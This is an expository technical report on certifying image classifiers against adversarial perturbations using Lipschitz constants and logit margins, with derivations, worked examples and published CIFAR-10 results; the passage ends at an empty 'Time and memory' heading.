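# Robustness certificates from Lipschitz bounds and logit margins, and the losses that train for them

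## Robustness certificates, margins and Lipschitz constants

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a classifier's prediction for a given input. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. One family of certificates rests on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Once this constant is known, producing a certificate takes only the single pass through the network that makes the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the condition behind these certificates to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, which used a slightly more general form.

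### Adversarial perturbations and failed defences

The demand for proofs of robustness grew out of a finding by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network misclassify it, and they found a tiny one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations.

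Random changes rarely produce an adversarial example. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same researchers added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore do well in ordinary noise tests even when a small change to almost any input would make it give a wrong answer.

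Researchers proposed many defences, most of which were later broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, the slope that an attacker follows to find a perturbation. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most papers proposing a defence are quickly refuted by other researchers. Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had attempted such tests.

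Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, while a defender has to rule out all of them, which no list of failed attacks can do. Even for adversarial training, the best of the defences they tested, the evidence is a list of failed attacks. This method trains a network on perturbed images found by attacking it. One such network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but that figure covers only the attacks they ran. As Brau and colleagues point out, the search inside adversarial training only approximates the worst perturbation, so the training minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

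### What a certificate proves

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Many networks then convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, but this preserves their order, so certificates can ignore it. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the margin is that logit minus the second largest. If the logits are 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", the network predicts "cat" with a margin of 0.5. In training, where the true class is known, the margin is instead the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is negative when the network is wrong.

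This report uses two measures of perturbation size. The L2 size is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. An L2 limit allows a large change to one value or small changes to all of them, whereas an L∞ limit allows every value to change by up to the full limit at once. Sizes below are L2 unless stated otherwise.

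A certified radius comes with a proof that no smaller perturbation of the given input can change the prediction. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. That input may be much farther away, so a small certified radius can mean either a fragile prediction or a weak proof. For this reason, Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the input's distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

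A certificate also proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies a truck as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every input in the certified neighbourhood as a cat. A classifier that labels every input "cat" has an infinite certified radius at every input. Proving that a prediction is correct would require the true label, which isn't available when the classifier is used.

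Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed test images, and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it has a certified radius of at least ε. Papers also call it certified robust accuracy (CRA) or verified robust accuracy (VRA). The always-"cat" classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10 by both measures.

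A network's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) reports both for one CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 72.2% on clean images and 64.1% under a standard gradient attack, and its certified accuracy was 58.3%. Its robust accuracy is therefore between 58.3% and 64.1%.

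### How large the certified changes are

A certified accuracy means little without its radius. The usual radii for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, all in L2. The odd-looking 36/255 comes from Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They wanted an L2 limit that would allow about the same volume of perturbations as an L∞ limit of 2/255, and they used the approximate conversion

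ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞,

where d is the number of dimensions. Setting d to 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, gives 36/255. Each pixel has three colour values, however, so the image really has 3,072 dimensions, and with that number the formula gives about 63/255. The field's standard radius is thus a good deal smaller than the argument behind it would suggest. The next two radii are its double and its triple.

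The table converts the radii into brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. It shows the change when a perturbation spreads evenly over a whole image and when it falls only on the three colour values of one pixel.

| L2 radius | Decimal | Every value of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32) | Every value of an ImageNet image (224 × 224) | One pixel, all three colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.65 levels | 0.09 levels | 21 levels |
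| 72/255 | 0.282 | 1.3 levels | 0.19 levels | 42 levels |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 1.9 levels | 0.28 levels | 62 levels |
| 1 | 1.000 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels | 147 levels |

An image file stores whole levels, so it cannot hold a shift of 0.65 levels in every value. A radius of 36/255 does allow a shift of one level in 1,296 of the 3,072 values. Turning a single black pixel white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, which is larger than all four radii. The same radius is also a weaker requirement per pixel on a larger image. Images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, have many more values than those in CIFAR-10, and a radius of 1 spread evenly over one of them changes each value by less than one level.

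Attack-based tests tend to use larger perturbations. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), for example, uses 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞ on CIFAR-10. A certified accuracy at 36/255 is therefore not directly comparable to an attacked accuracy at 0.5.

### The Lipschitz constant

Bound propagation is one of several ways to obtain a certificate. It passes the whole set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, computing at each step a region guaranteed to contain every possible value. If the predicted class has the highest logit everywhere in the final region, no permitted input can change the prediction. Wong and colleagues' method works this way.

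Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a classifier that takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. A more lopsided vote gives a larger certified radius. The guarantee is statistical. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used 100,000 noisy samples for a certificate and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that it was wrong.

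The Lipschitz route needs neither regions nor votes, only a speed limit. Take a function f of one number whose graph never rises or falls by more than 3 units per unit of input, and suppose that f(5) = 6. Then f cannot reach zero anywhere strictly between 3 and 7, because losing 6 units at a rate of at most 3 takes a distance of at least 2. One evaluation has settled the matter for infinitely many inputs. In general, a function has Lipschitz constant at most L if

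‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, with a stated norm on each side. The function |x| has constant 1. The function x² has no finite constant over the whole line, since it keeps getting steeper.

For a classifier, the margin corresponds to f(5), and the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. With L2 distances, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits. The predicted label has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary.

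A bound on L can be computed from the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights. The constant b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the most that W can stretch a vector. This is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. Convolutions are also linear, so the same reasoning applies to them. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two values farther apart and has Lipschitz constant 1.

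Layers in sequence multiply. If the first can stretch a difference by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together can stretch it by at most L₁ · L₂. Carrying this through the whole network gives the product bound:

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

Szegedy and colleagues had already written this down in 2013 and computed the layer constants of AlexNet. The eight values range from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 793,000, even without the normalization layers. With that constant, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly 0.000009, hundreds of times smaller than one brightness level in one pixel value. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial perturbations, but a large one does not show that any exist.

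The product is often far too large, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the matrix above feeds into a second one that halves the first coordinate and triples the second. The product bound is 9, but together the two matrices multiply every vector by exactly 1.5. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) compared a layer-by-layer bound for an ordinarily trained network with the steepest slope they could find by searching. The bound was about 40 times larger, though part of that gap may exist because the search could have missed steeper slopes. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard and in practice infeasible for large networks, so researchers typically control the product instead, as *LiST* (2026) describes.

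There are two main ways to keep the Lipschitz constant small. One is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the layers' norms, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so it encourages a small constant but doesn't guarantee one, and a sound bound still has to be computed after training. The other way is to build each layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1, for instance by dividing the weight matrix by its spectral norm or by restricting it to orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. A stack of such layers is a 1-Lipschitz network whatever values its parameters take, and Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common design. The choice of 1 is a convention, since multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten and leaves the certified radius unchanged.

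This is also why a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56 and for a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet-56's margin falls from 10.2 at the image to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the smallest test radius. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

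Two tasks remain. The first is to find a valid and tight bound on the Lipschitz constant. The second is to train for margin, because a 1-Lipschitz network that learns only to classify correctly may have sound certificates with radii close to zero. The second task is far from finished. Prach and Lampert (2024) wrote in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the field still did not know how to train classifiers with both high accuracy and guaranteed robustness, although people are usually accurate and robust on the same visual tasks. Prach and Lampert suspect that the main obstacle is the amount of training data.

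## How a logit margin becomes a certified radius

The formula for the certified radius, margin/(√2 · L), took several years to develop. Szegedy and colleagues bounded L in 2013 but did not derive a radius for individual images from it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantee for individual inputs. They computed it for neural networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples. A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the version with √2 · L and applied Lipschitz certificates to much deeper networks, including a 16-layer residual network.

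### Where the √2 comes from

Let f(x) be the vector of logits for an input x, let y be the predicted class, and let j be any other class. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ that lowers the logit of y by a and raises the logit of j by b. The gap between the two logits shrinks by a + b, so the prediction can change to j only if a + b is at least the original gap.

The Lipschitz constant limits a and b jointly. The squared length of the change in the logit vector is the sum of the squared changes in all the logits, and a² and b² are two of the terms in that sum. Therefore

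a² + b² ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖².

It remains to find the largest value of a + b that this limit allows. Since (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)², the sum is largest when a and b are equal, and

a + b ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

For example, suppose that L · ‖δ‖ = 1, so the logit vector can move a distance of at most 1. If only one logit changes, the gap shrinks by at most 1. If the top logit falls by 0.707 while its rival rises by 0.707, the logit vector still moves a distance of 1, but the gap shrinks by 1.414. The factor √2 accounts for this worst case.

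For every rival j, then,

f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x) − f_j(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The amount subtracted is the same for every rival, so the runner-up, which starts with the smallest gap, sets the limit. Its gap is the margin, and it stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

A perturbation of exactly this size could make the two logits tie, so the certificate covers only smaller ones. The certificate also requires L to be a true upper bound, because an underestimate would make the radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the true class instead of the predicted one, so their version certifies only correct predictions.

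### Separate bounds for each logit

Some methods bound each logit separately instead of bounding the whole vector. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, start from a constant K_i for each class i, such that a perturbation δ changes logit i by at most K_i · ‖δ‖. In the worst case the predicted logit falls by its full allowance while a rival rises by its own. The gap then shrinks by (K_y + K_j) · ‖δ‖, and the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals j, of

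(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / (K_y + K_j).

A class with a lower logit than the runner-up can limit the certified radius if its Lipschitz constant is large enough. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 0.5 below that of class y, with K_y + K_j = 1, and another class's logit is 1 below, with K_y + K_j = 4. The runner-up cannot overtake class y within a distance of 0.5, but the other class might overtake it at 0.25.

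Leino and colleagues call their worst-case assumption conservative because it lets both logits move by their full allowances at once. It can give a smaller radius than the √2 formula, depending on what is known about the network. If we know only that the whole logit vector has Lipschitz constant L, then each logit has a constant of at most L, and adding the two bounds gives a radius of margin/(2L). This is 29% smaller than margin/(√2 · L) because adding the bounds ignores the joint limit on how far the two logits can move.

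Separate bounds on the logits can also certify a larger radius than a bound on the whole logit vector. Suppose that each of C logits has Lipschitz constant 1 and that nothing else is known. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that a vector of several outputs has a constant of at most the square root of the sum of their squared constants, which is √C here. The vector formula then certifies margin/4.47 for ten classes and margin/44.7 for a thousand, while the separate bounds certify margin/2 in both cases. Both certificates are valid, so a program with both kinds of bound can report the larger radius.

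### Other norms, and why the formula cannot be improved

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove the certificate by a different argument that extends easily to other norms. To change the prediction, a perturbation has to move the logit vector to a point where another class's logit equals or exceeds the predicted class's. In L2, the nearest such point is margin/√2 away, where the top logit has fallen by half the margin and the runner-up has risen by half. If the logit vector moves by at most L per unit of change in the input, reaching that point takes an input change of at least margin/(√2 · L).

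The Lp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute entries, each raised to the power p. L1 is the plain sum, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. Measured in Lp, the halfway point is 2^(1/p) · margin/2 away, so the certified radius is

margin / (2^(1/q) · L), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This formula uses the same Lp norm for the input change and the logit change. The constant L depends on the norm, so a value computed for L2 is not valid in the L∞ formula.

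If the change in the logit vector is measured in the L1 norm, the movements of the two logits add up to at most L · ‖δ‖, so the radius is margin/L. In the L∞ norm, each logit can move by up to L · ‖δ‖ regardless of the other, so the radius is margin/(2L). Separate Lipschitz bounds of L on each logit give the same radius as the L∞ case, because bounding the L∞ norm of a vector means bounding the size of every entry by the same amount.

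Zhang and colleagues also show that the formula is tight, meaning that no one can prove a larger radius from the margin and L alone. For any margin and any L, there is a function with Lipschitz constant L whose top two logits meet exactly at the certified radius. In L2, a two-class example is a network with logits L · s/√2 and −L · s/√2, where s is a single coordinate of the input. At s = 3 its margin is 3 · √2 · L, so the formula gives a radius of 3, and the prediction does change at s = 0. Proving a larger radius for a particular network requires more information about it, such as how its logits change relative to one another.

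### A three-class example

A small classifier illustrates the formulas. Its backbone (every layer except the last) is 1-Lipschitz. The last layer multiplies the backbone's output by three unit-length rows of weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, one for each class. The dot product of w₁ and w₂ is 0.5, so the first two logits depend on partly similar features, while w₃ is orthogonal to both. For one input, the logits are 1.30, 0.90 and 0.20, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.40.

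The vector formula needs the spectral norm of the last layer. The matrix of dot products between the rows has eigenvalues 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the spectral norm is the square root of the largest, √1.5 or about 1.22. The backbone's constant is 1, so L is at most √1.5 for the whole network, and the certified radius is

0.40 / (√2 · √1.5) = 0.40 / √3 ≈ 0.231.

With separate bounds, each logit has Lipschitz constant 1 because its row has length 1, so the radius is 0.40/(1 + 1) = 0.20. The third class trails by 1.10, so it does not affect either result. If we knew only the lengths of the rows and not the angles between them, we would have to use √3 as the vector's constant, which gives a radius of 0.163.

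All three radii lie between 36/255 (about 0.141) and 72/255 (about 0.282). The input therefore counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 if class 1 is correct, but not at 72/255. To reach 72/255 with the vector formula, the network would need a margin of 0.49 instead of 0.40.

These certificates still count logit changes that don't affect the gap between two logits. The logit vector changes fastest when the backbone output moves in the direction midway between w₁ and w₂. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the first two logits by 0.866 each, so the logit vector changes by the full √1.5, but the gap between them stays the same. A class-pair bound avoids counting such movement because it bounds the difference between two logits directly.

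Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten changes neither certificate. The margin grows to 4.0, but the spectral norm grows to about 12.2 and the separate bounds to 10, so the radii stay at 0.231 and 0.20. The softmax probability of class 1 still rises from 50% to 98%, so the network's confidence indicates robustness no better than its raw margin does.

### The radius as a lower bound on distance

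How far the certified radius falls short of the distance to the decision boundary depends on the network, and Hein and Andriushchenko's proof helps to explain the shortfall. They follow the gap between two logits along the straight line from x to x + δ. At each point, the gradient of the gap has a size, which is the steepest rate at which the gap can change there in any direction. To close the gap, the perturbation must satisfy

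‖δ‖ ≥ gap / (average steepness along the line).

The line may not run in the steepest direction, so even this bound can be smaller than the true distance. The average is also unknown in practice because it depends on the attacker's perturbation. Hein and Andriushchenko replace it with the greatest steepness in a ball around x, so their guarantee cannot extend beyond that ball. A certificate based on a global constant uses the greatest steepness anywhere in the input space.

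In both cases the certificate assumes that the gap closes at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. For example, a two-class network might have a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other, that never changes faster than 1 per unit of input. If the score changes at a rate of only 0.5 between an input and the boundary two units away, then the score at that input is 1, so the certified radius is 1, half the true distance.

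The limits on pixel values can widen the shortfall, because the nearest point with a different prediction may have a pixel darker than black or brighter than white and so not be a valid image. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that we need to bound the steepness only over valid images, which can enlarge the guarantee.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the shortfall in stages. They compared four quantities, each of which is at most as large as the next:

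- the margin divided by the bound on L that they computed
- the margin divided by the true global constant
- the margin divided by the true local constant, which applies only near the input
- the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation

For an ordinarily trained network, the first step was a factor of about 40, the second 1.13 and the third 1.82. The typical certified radius was 0.012, while the typical attack succeeded at 0.97, about 80 times farther away. Most of that difference came from the loose bound on L, but even a perfect local constant would have certified only a little over half the distance at which the attack succeeded. For an adversarially trained network, the third step was a factor of more than 2.4.

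The same researchers then trained a network to have large certified radii. Its three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and a typical successful attack was only 1.72 times as large as the certified radius. All these factors are estimates, partly because the researchers' attack, DeepFool, does not always find the smallest perturbation.

### Classifiers whose certificate equals the distance

For a linear classifier the shortfall can disappear. The gap between two logits changes at the same rate everywhere, so Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, which uses the steepness of that gap, equals the distance to the boundary. If the backbone in the three-class example only rotated its input, the whole classifier would be linear. Since w₁ − w₂ has length 1, the boundary would be exactly 0.40 away. The vector formula would give 0.231, little more than half that distance, because it uses the steepness of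 the whole logit vector.

A nonlinear classifier with two classes can also have exact certificates if its score is the signed distance to the boundary. The size of this score is the distance from the input to the nearest input of the other class, and its sign gives the predicted class. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that this function is always 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs a distance r apart belong to the same class, the point of the other class nearest to the first input is at most r farther from the second, so their scores differ by at most r. If they belong to different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most r. Their scores have opposite signs, so this sum is the difference between the scores. The argument for different classes requires every point on the line to be a valid input, which holds for images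 because any mixture of two images is also an image.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant doesn't restrict which decision boundaries a two-class classifier can have. However irregular the boundary, the sign of the signed distance to it, s, gives the same decisions as the classifier, and s has Lipschitz constant 1. A network with logits s/√2 and −s/√2 is also 1-Lipschitz, and the formula margin/(√2 · L) then gives exactly the distance to the boundary. A jagged boundary still gives small certificates, but only because many inputs are close to it.

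The signed distance to a decision boundary has no sharp transitions, which answers an objection that Hein and Andriushchenko raised against global Lipschitz constants. They argued that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, so its global constant would reflect only the sharp transitions and give poor certificates. This is true of a score with that shape, but the signed distance represents the same boundary.

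Leino and colleagues used a similar idea to prove a theorem about finite sets of inputs. Suppose that local constants certify a classifier at radius ε on every input in the set. Inputs with different predictions must then be more than 2ε apart, or their certified neighbourhoods would overlap. They divide the space into cells, each containing the points closest to one input, and use the walls between differently labelled cells as the decision boundary. Every input in the set is more than ε from such a wall. A score that grows steadily with distance from the walls therefore certifies all of these inputs at ε with a single global constant.

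The theorem shows that such a function exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Leino and colleagues add that the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant may be too loose to certify the inputs, even when the true constant is small enough.

Some researchers have tried to design networks that output the distance to the decision boundary directly. According to Brau and colleagues, if a smooth two-class score has a gradient of length exactly 1 in a region around the boundary, it equals the signed distance near that boundary. They call classifiers designed this way signed distance classifiers. The certificate from such a classifier is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, computed without running an attack.

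*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to learn a signed distance from examples of a single class. The method generates artificial inputs that fill the rest of the image space, except for a gap of width 2ε around the real class, and trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate them from the real examples.

Most 1-Lipschitz networks don't give exact certificates, because their layers only guarantee a slope of at most 1, and an exact certificate needs a slope of exactly 1 on the way to the boundary. ReLU, for example, has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so small changes in those inputs don't affect the score. Wherever the score changes more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows, the certificate underestimates the distance to the boundary.

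## Tighter certificates from class-pair and local Lipschitz bounds

Two refinements can enlarge the certificates derived so far. A class-pair bound limits how much the gap between two particular logits can change, and a local bound limits how steep the network is only near one input. Class-pair bounds take almost no computation, while local bounds require extra computation for every image.

### A constant for each pair of classes

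Most classifiers end in a linear layer. If g(x) is the output of the backbone, then logit i is w_i · g(x) + b_i, where w_i is a row of the last weight matrix and b_i is a constant. The gap between the predicted class y and a rival j is therefore

f_y(x) − f_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · g(x) + b_y − b_j.

A perturbation δ changes only g(x) in this expression. If the backbone has Lipschitz constant at most L_sub, then g(x) moves by at most L_sub · ‖δ‖. Taking the dot product with w_y − w_j multiplies this movement by at most the length of w_y − w_j, so the gap changes by at most

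L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖.

Tsuzuku and colleagues give this bound as an alternative to their √2 formula and use it for the certificates in their experiments. Leino and colleagues prove that the corresponding certificate holds for any valid bound on the difference between two logits, whether or not the last layer is linear.

The predicted class has to stay ahead of every rival, so the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals j, of

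(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / (L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖).

As with separate bounds on the logits, the runner-up does not always determine the radius. A class with a lower logit can determine it if its row of weights is far from the predicted class's row.

In the three-class example, the backbone is 1-Lipschitz, so L_sub is 1. The squared distance between two rows of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product. The dot product of w₁ and w₂ is 0.5, so they are 1 apart, while w₁ and w₃ are orthogonal and √2 apart. Class 1 leads class 2 by 0.40 and class 3 by 1.10, which gives

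- 0.40 / 1 = 0.40 against class 2
- 1.10 / √2 ≈ 0.778 against class 3.

The certified radius is 0.40, compared with 0.231 from the √2 formula and 0.20 from separate bounds on the logits. If class 1 is correct, the input now counts towards certified accuracy at a radius of 72/255 (about 0.282), but not at 108/255 (about 0.424).

The runner-up still determines the radius here. If the logit of class 3 were 0.80 instead, class 3 would still be third, 0.50 behind class 1, but its ratio would be 0.50/√2, or about 0.354. That is less than 0.40, so class 3 would determine the radius.

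If all three methods use the same bound on the backbone, the class-pair radius is never smaller than the other two. The class-pair bound uses ‖w_y − w_j‖, while separate bounds use ‖w_y‖ + ‖w_j‖, which is at least as large by the triangle inequality. The √2 formula uses √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer's weight matrix, which is also at least ‖w_y − w_j‖. When the rows of that matrix are orthonormal, every pair is √2 apart and the spectral norm is 1, so the class-pair and √2 formulas agree.

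The advantage can be large when the rows have a common component. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the gaps between them and the class-pair bounds don't change. But the spectral norm can grow without limit, and as it does, the radius from the √2 formula shrinks towards zero.

The distances between rows depend only on the weights, so a program can compute them once after training. There are 45 distances for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. Each certificate then takes one division per rival class.

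### Last-layer normalization

Class-pair bounds also allow a different design for the last layer. Many 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal matrices throughout, so the rows of the last layer have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that this interferes with learning. To raise one class's logit by changing the last layer, training has to turn that class's row and then turn the others to keep them all orthogonal. They expect this to erase some of what the network has learned about the other classes. The problem should grow with the number of classes, because each row has to be orthogonal to 9 others on CIFAR-10 and to 99 on CIFAR-100.

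Their remedy is to drop the orthogonality requirement in the last layer and certify with class-pair bounds. When they left the weights free, the rows often grew long and the certificates became smaller, which they attribute to the larger distances between long rows. That explanation is incomplete, since making every row ten times longer also makes the logit gaps ten times larger (apart from the constants b_i). A likely further reason is that longer rows let a network reduce its training loss without increasing its certified radii.

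Singla and colleagues therefore divide each row by its length before computing the logits, a step they call last-layer normalization. The rows can still point in any direction, so two similar classes can have nearly equal rows. Even a small gap between their logits then certifies a sizeable radius.

Singla and colleagues tested the change on CIFAR-100 with eight networks of 5 to 40 layers. In every network, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.1 to 4.8 points. The 15-layer network gained most, going from 42.9% to 47.7% in clean accuracy and from 28.8% to 33.5% in certified accuracy. The 40-layer network gained least. On CIFAR-10 they saw no significant gain, which fits their argument about the number of classes.

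The improvement must come from what the networks learned once their rows no longer had to be orthogonal. A tighter certificate cannot explain the rise in clean accuracy, because certification doesn't change predictions. The class-pair formula also would not have enlarged the original networks' certificates, because their rows were already orthogonal.

### Local bounds and inactive units

A class-pair bound still relies on L_sub, which for a global certificate has to hold over the whole input space. A local bound has to hold only within a ball around the input. If the ball has radius ε and L_local is a bound on the network's constant inside it, the prediction is certified at ε when

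margin > √2 · L_local · ε.

Like Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, this certificate cannot extend beyond the ball. A smaller ball usually gives a tighter constant but also lowers the maximum certified radius.

ReLU makes local bounds possible because it is flat for negative inputs. If a unit's input stays below zero throughout the ball, its output stays at zero and no change can pass through it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, turn this into a method with three steps:

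1. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the input of every unit over the whole ball, using bound propagation.
2. For each unit whose output cannot change, delete the row of weights that produces its input and the column of weights in the next layer that reads its output.
3. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

Deleting a row removes one entry from a matrix's output, and deleting a column restricts its inputs. Neither can increase the maximum factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, so the local bound is never larger than the product bound.

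The limits in the first step can be loose because they have to be quick to compute. Huang and colleagues compute them in two ways and keep the tighter result for each unit. One method tracks a range for each unit separately, and the other uses the norms of the preceding layers to bound how far the whole vector of values can move.

An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. Huang and colleagues add an upper threshold, learned for each unit, above which the output is also constant. They illustrate the effect with a three-input network in which two layers each multiply the coordinates by 3, 2 and 1. A ReLU clipped at 1 follows each of these layers, and a final layer sums the three results. The product bound is 3 · 3 · √3, or about 15.6.

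For the input (1, −1, 0) and a ball of radius 0.1, the three values after the first layer lie between 2.7 and 3.3, between −2.2 and −1.8, and between −0.1 and 0.1. The first unit stays at its upper threshold and the second stays at zero, so only the third can change. The same is true after the second layer, so only the weights of 1 remain and the local bound is 1. Without the upper threshold, the first unit would also vary and the bound would be 3 · 3 · √2, or about 12.7. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from the upper threshold, which changes the function the network computes.

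Huang and colleagues delete only constant units, which guarantees that the bound never gets worse. Units that are always switched on could also tighten the bound. Such a unit passes its input through unchanged, so the matrices on either side of it can be merged into one, whose norm can be much smaller than the product of the separate norms. But when Huang and colleagues worked this out for a three-layer network, the bound split into four terms, one for each combination of always-on and varying units, and the sum of these terms can exceed the ordinary product bound.

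### What training with local bounds gained

Huang and colleagues applied this local bound to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with box constrained propagation (BCP), a 2020 method by Lee, Lee and Park that combines ranges for individual units with global layer norms. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. It reached 54.3% when they also used the local bound during training.

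The table shows their results for a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The MaxMin activation function takes its inputs in pairs and outputs the larger and smaller value in each pair. It has no flat region, so Huang and colleagues clip its outputs to create one.

| Training loss | Activation | Bound used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
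| Leino and colleagues | ReLU | global | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| Leino and colleagues | clipped ReLU | local | 76.4% | 51.3% |
| BCP | ReLU | global, with unit ranges | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| BCP | clipped ReLU | local | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| Leino and colleagues | MaxMin | global | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| BCP | clipped MaxMin | local | 77.4% | 60.7% |

With ReLU, local bounds added two or three points of certified accuracy and five or six points of clean accuracy. Switching from ReLU to MaxMin raised certified accuracy more, by about nine points for the network trained with Leino and colleagues' loss and a global bound. The two MaxMin rows differ in their loss as well as their bound, so the 2.3-point gain may not come from the local bound alone. The local results are also the best of three runs, and for the 54.3% network the average was 54.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6.

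The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With BCP's loss and ReLU, certified accuracy rose from 20.0% to 20.7%. In those experiments, Huang and colleagues added a penalty, which they did not use on CIFAR-10, for units whose outputs could still vary within the ball. Without it, certified accuracy was 19.9%.

Even after training, the local bound was only moderately tighter than the global one. In the locally trained network, which certified 54.3% of test images, the global bound was 7.89 and the local bound averaged 6.68, a reduction of 15%. In the ordinary BCP network, the corresponding bounds were 11.35 and 11.08. The global bound alone would have certified 51.0% of test images in the locally trained network, almost the same share as in the BCP network, so using the local bound at test time added 3.3 points. The locally trained network also had five points more clean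 accuracy than the BCP network.

Huang and colleagues found that their network had a tighter bound than the BCP network but also more varying units. They infer that it had learned to switch off the units that contribute most to the Lipschitz constant and keep the others active, which helps clean accuracy.

### Time and memory

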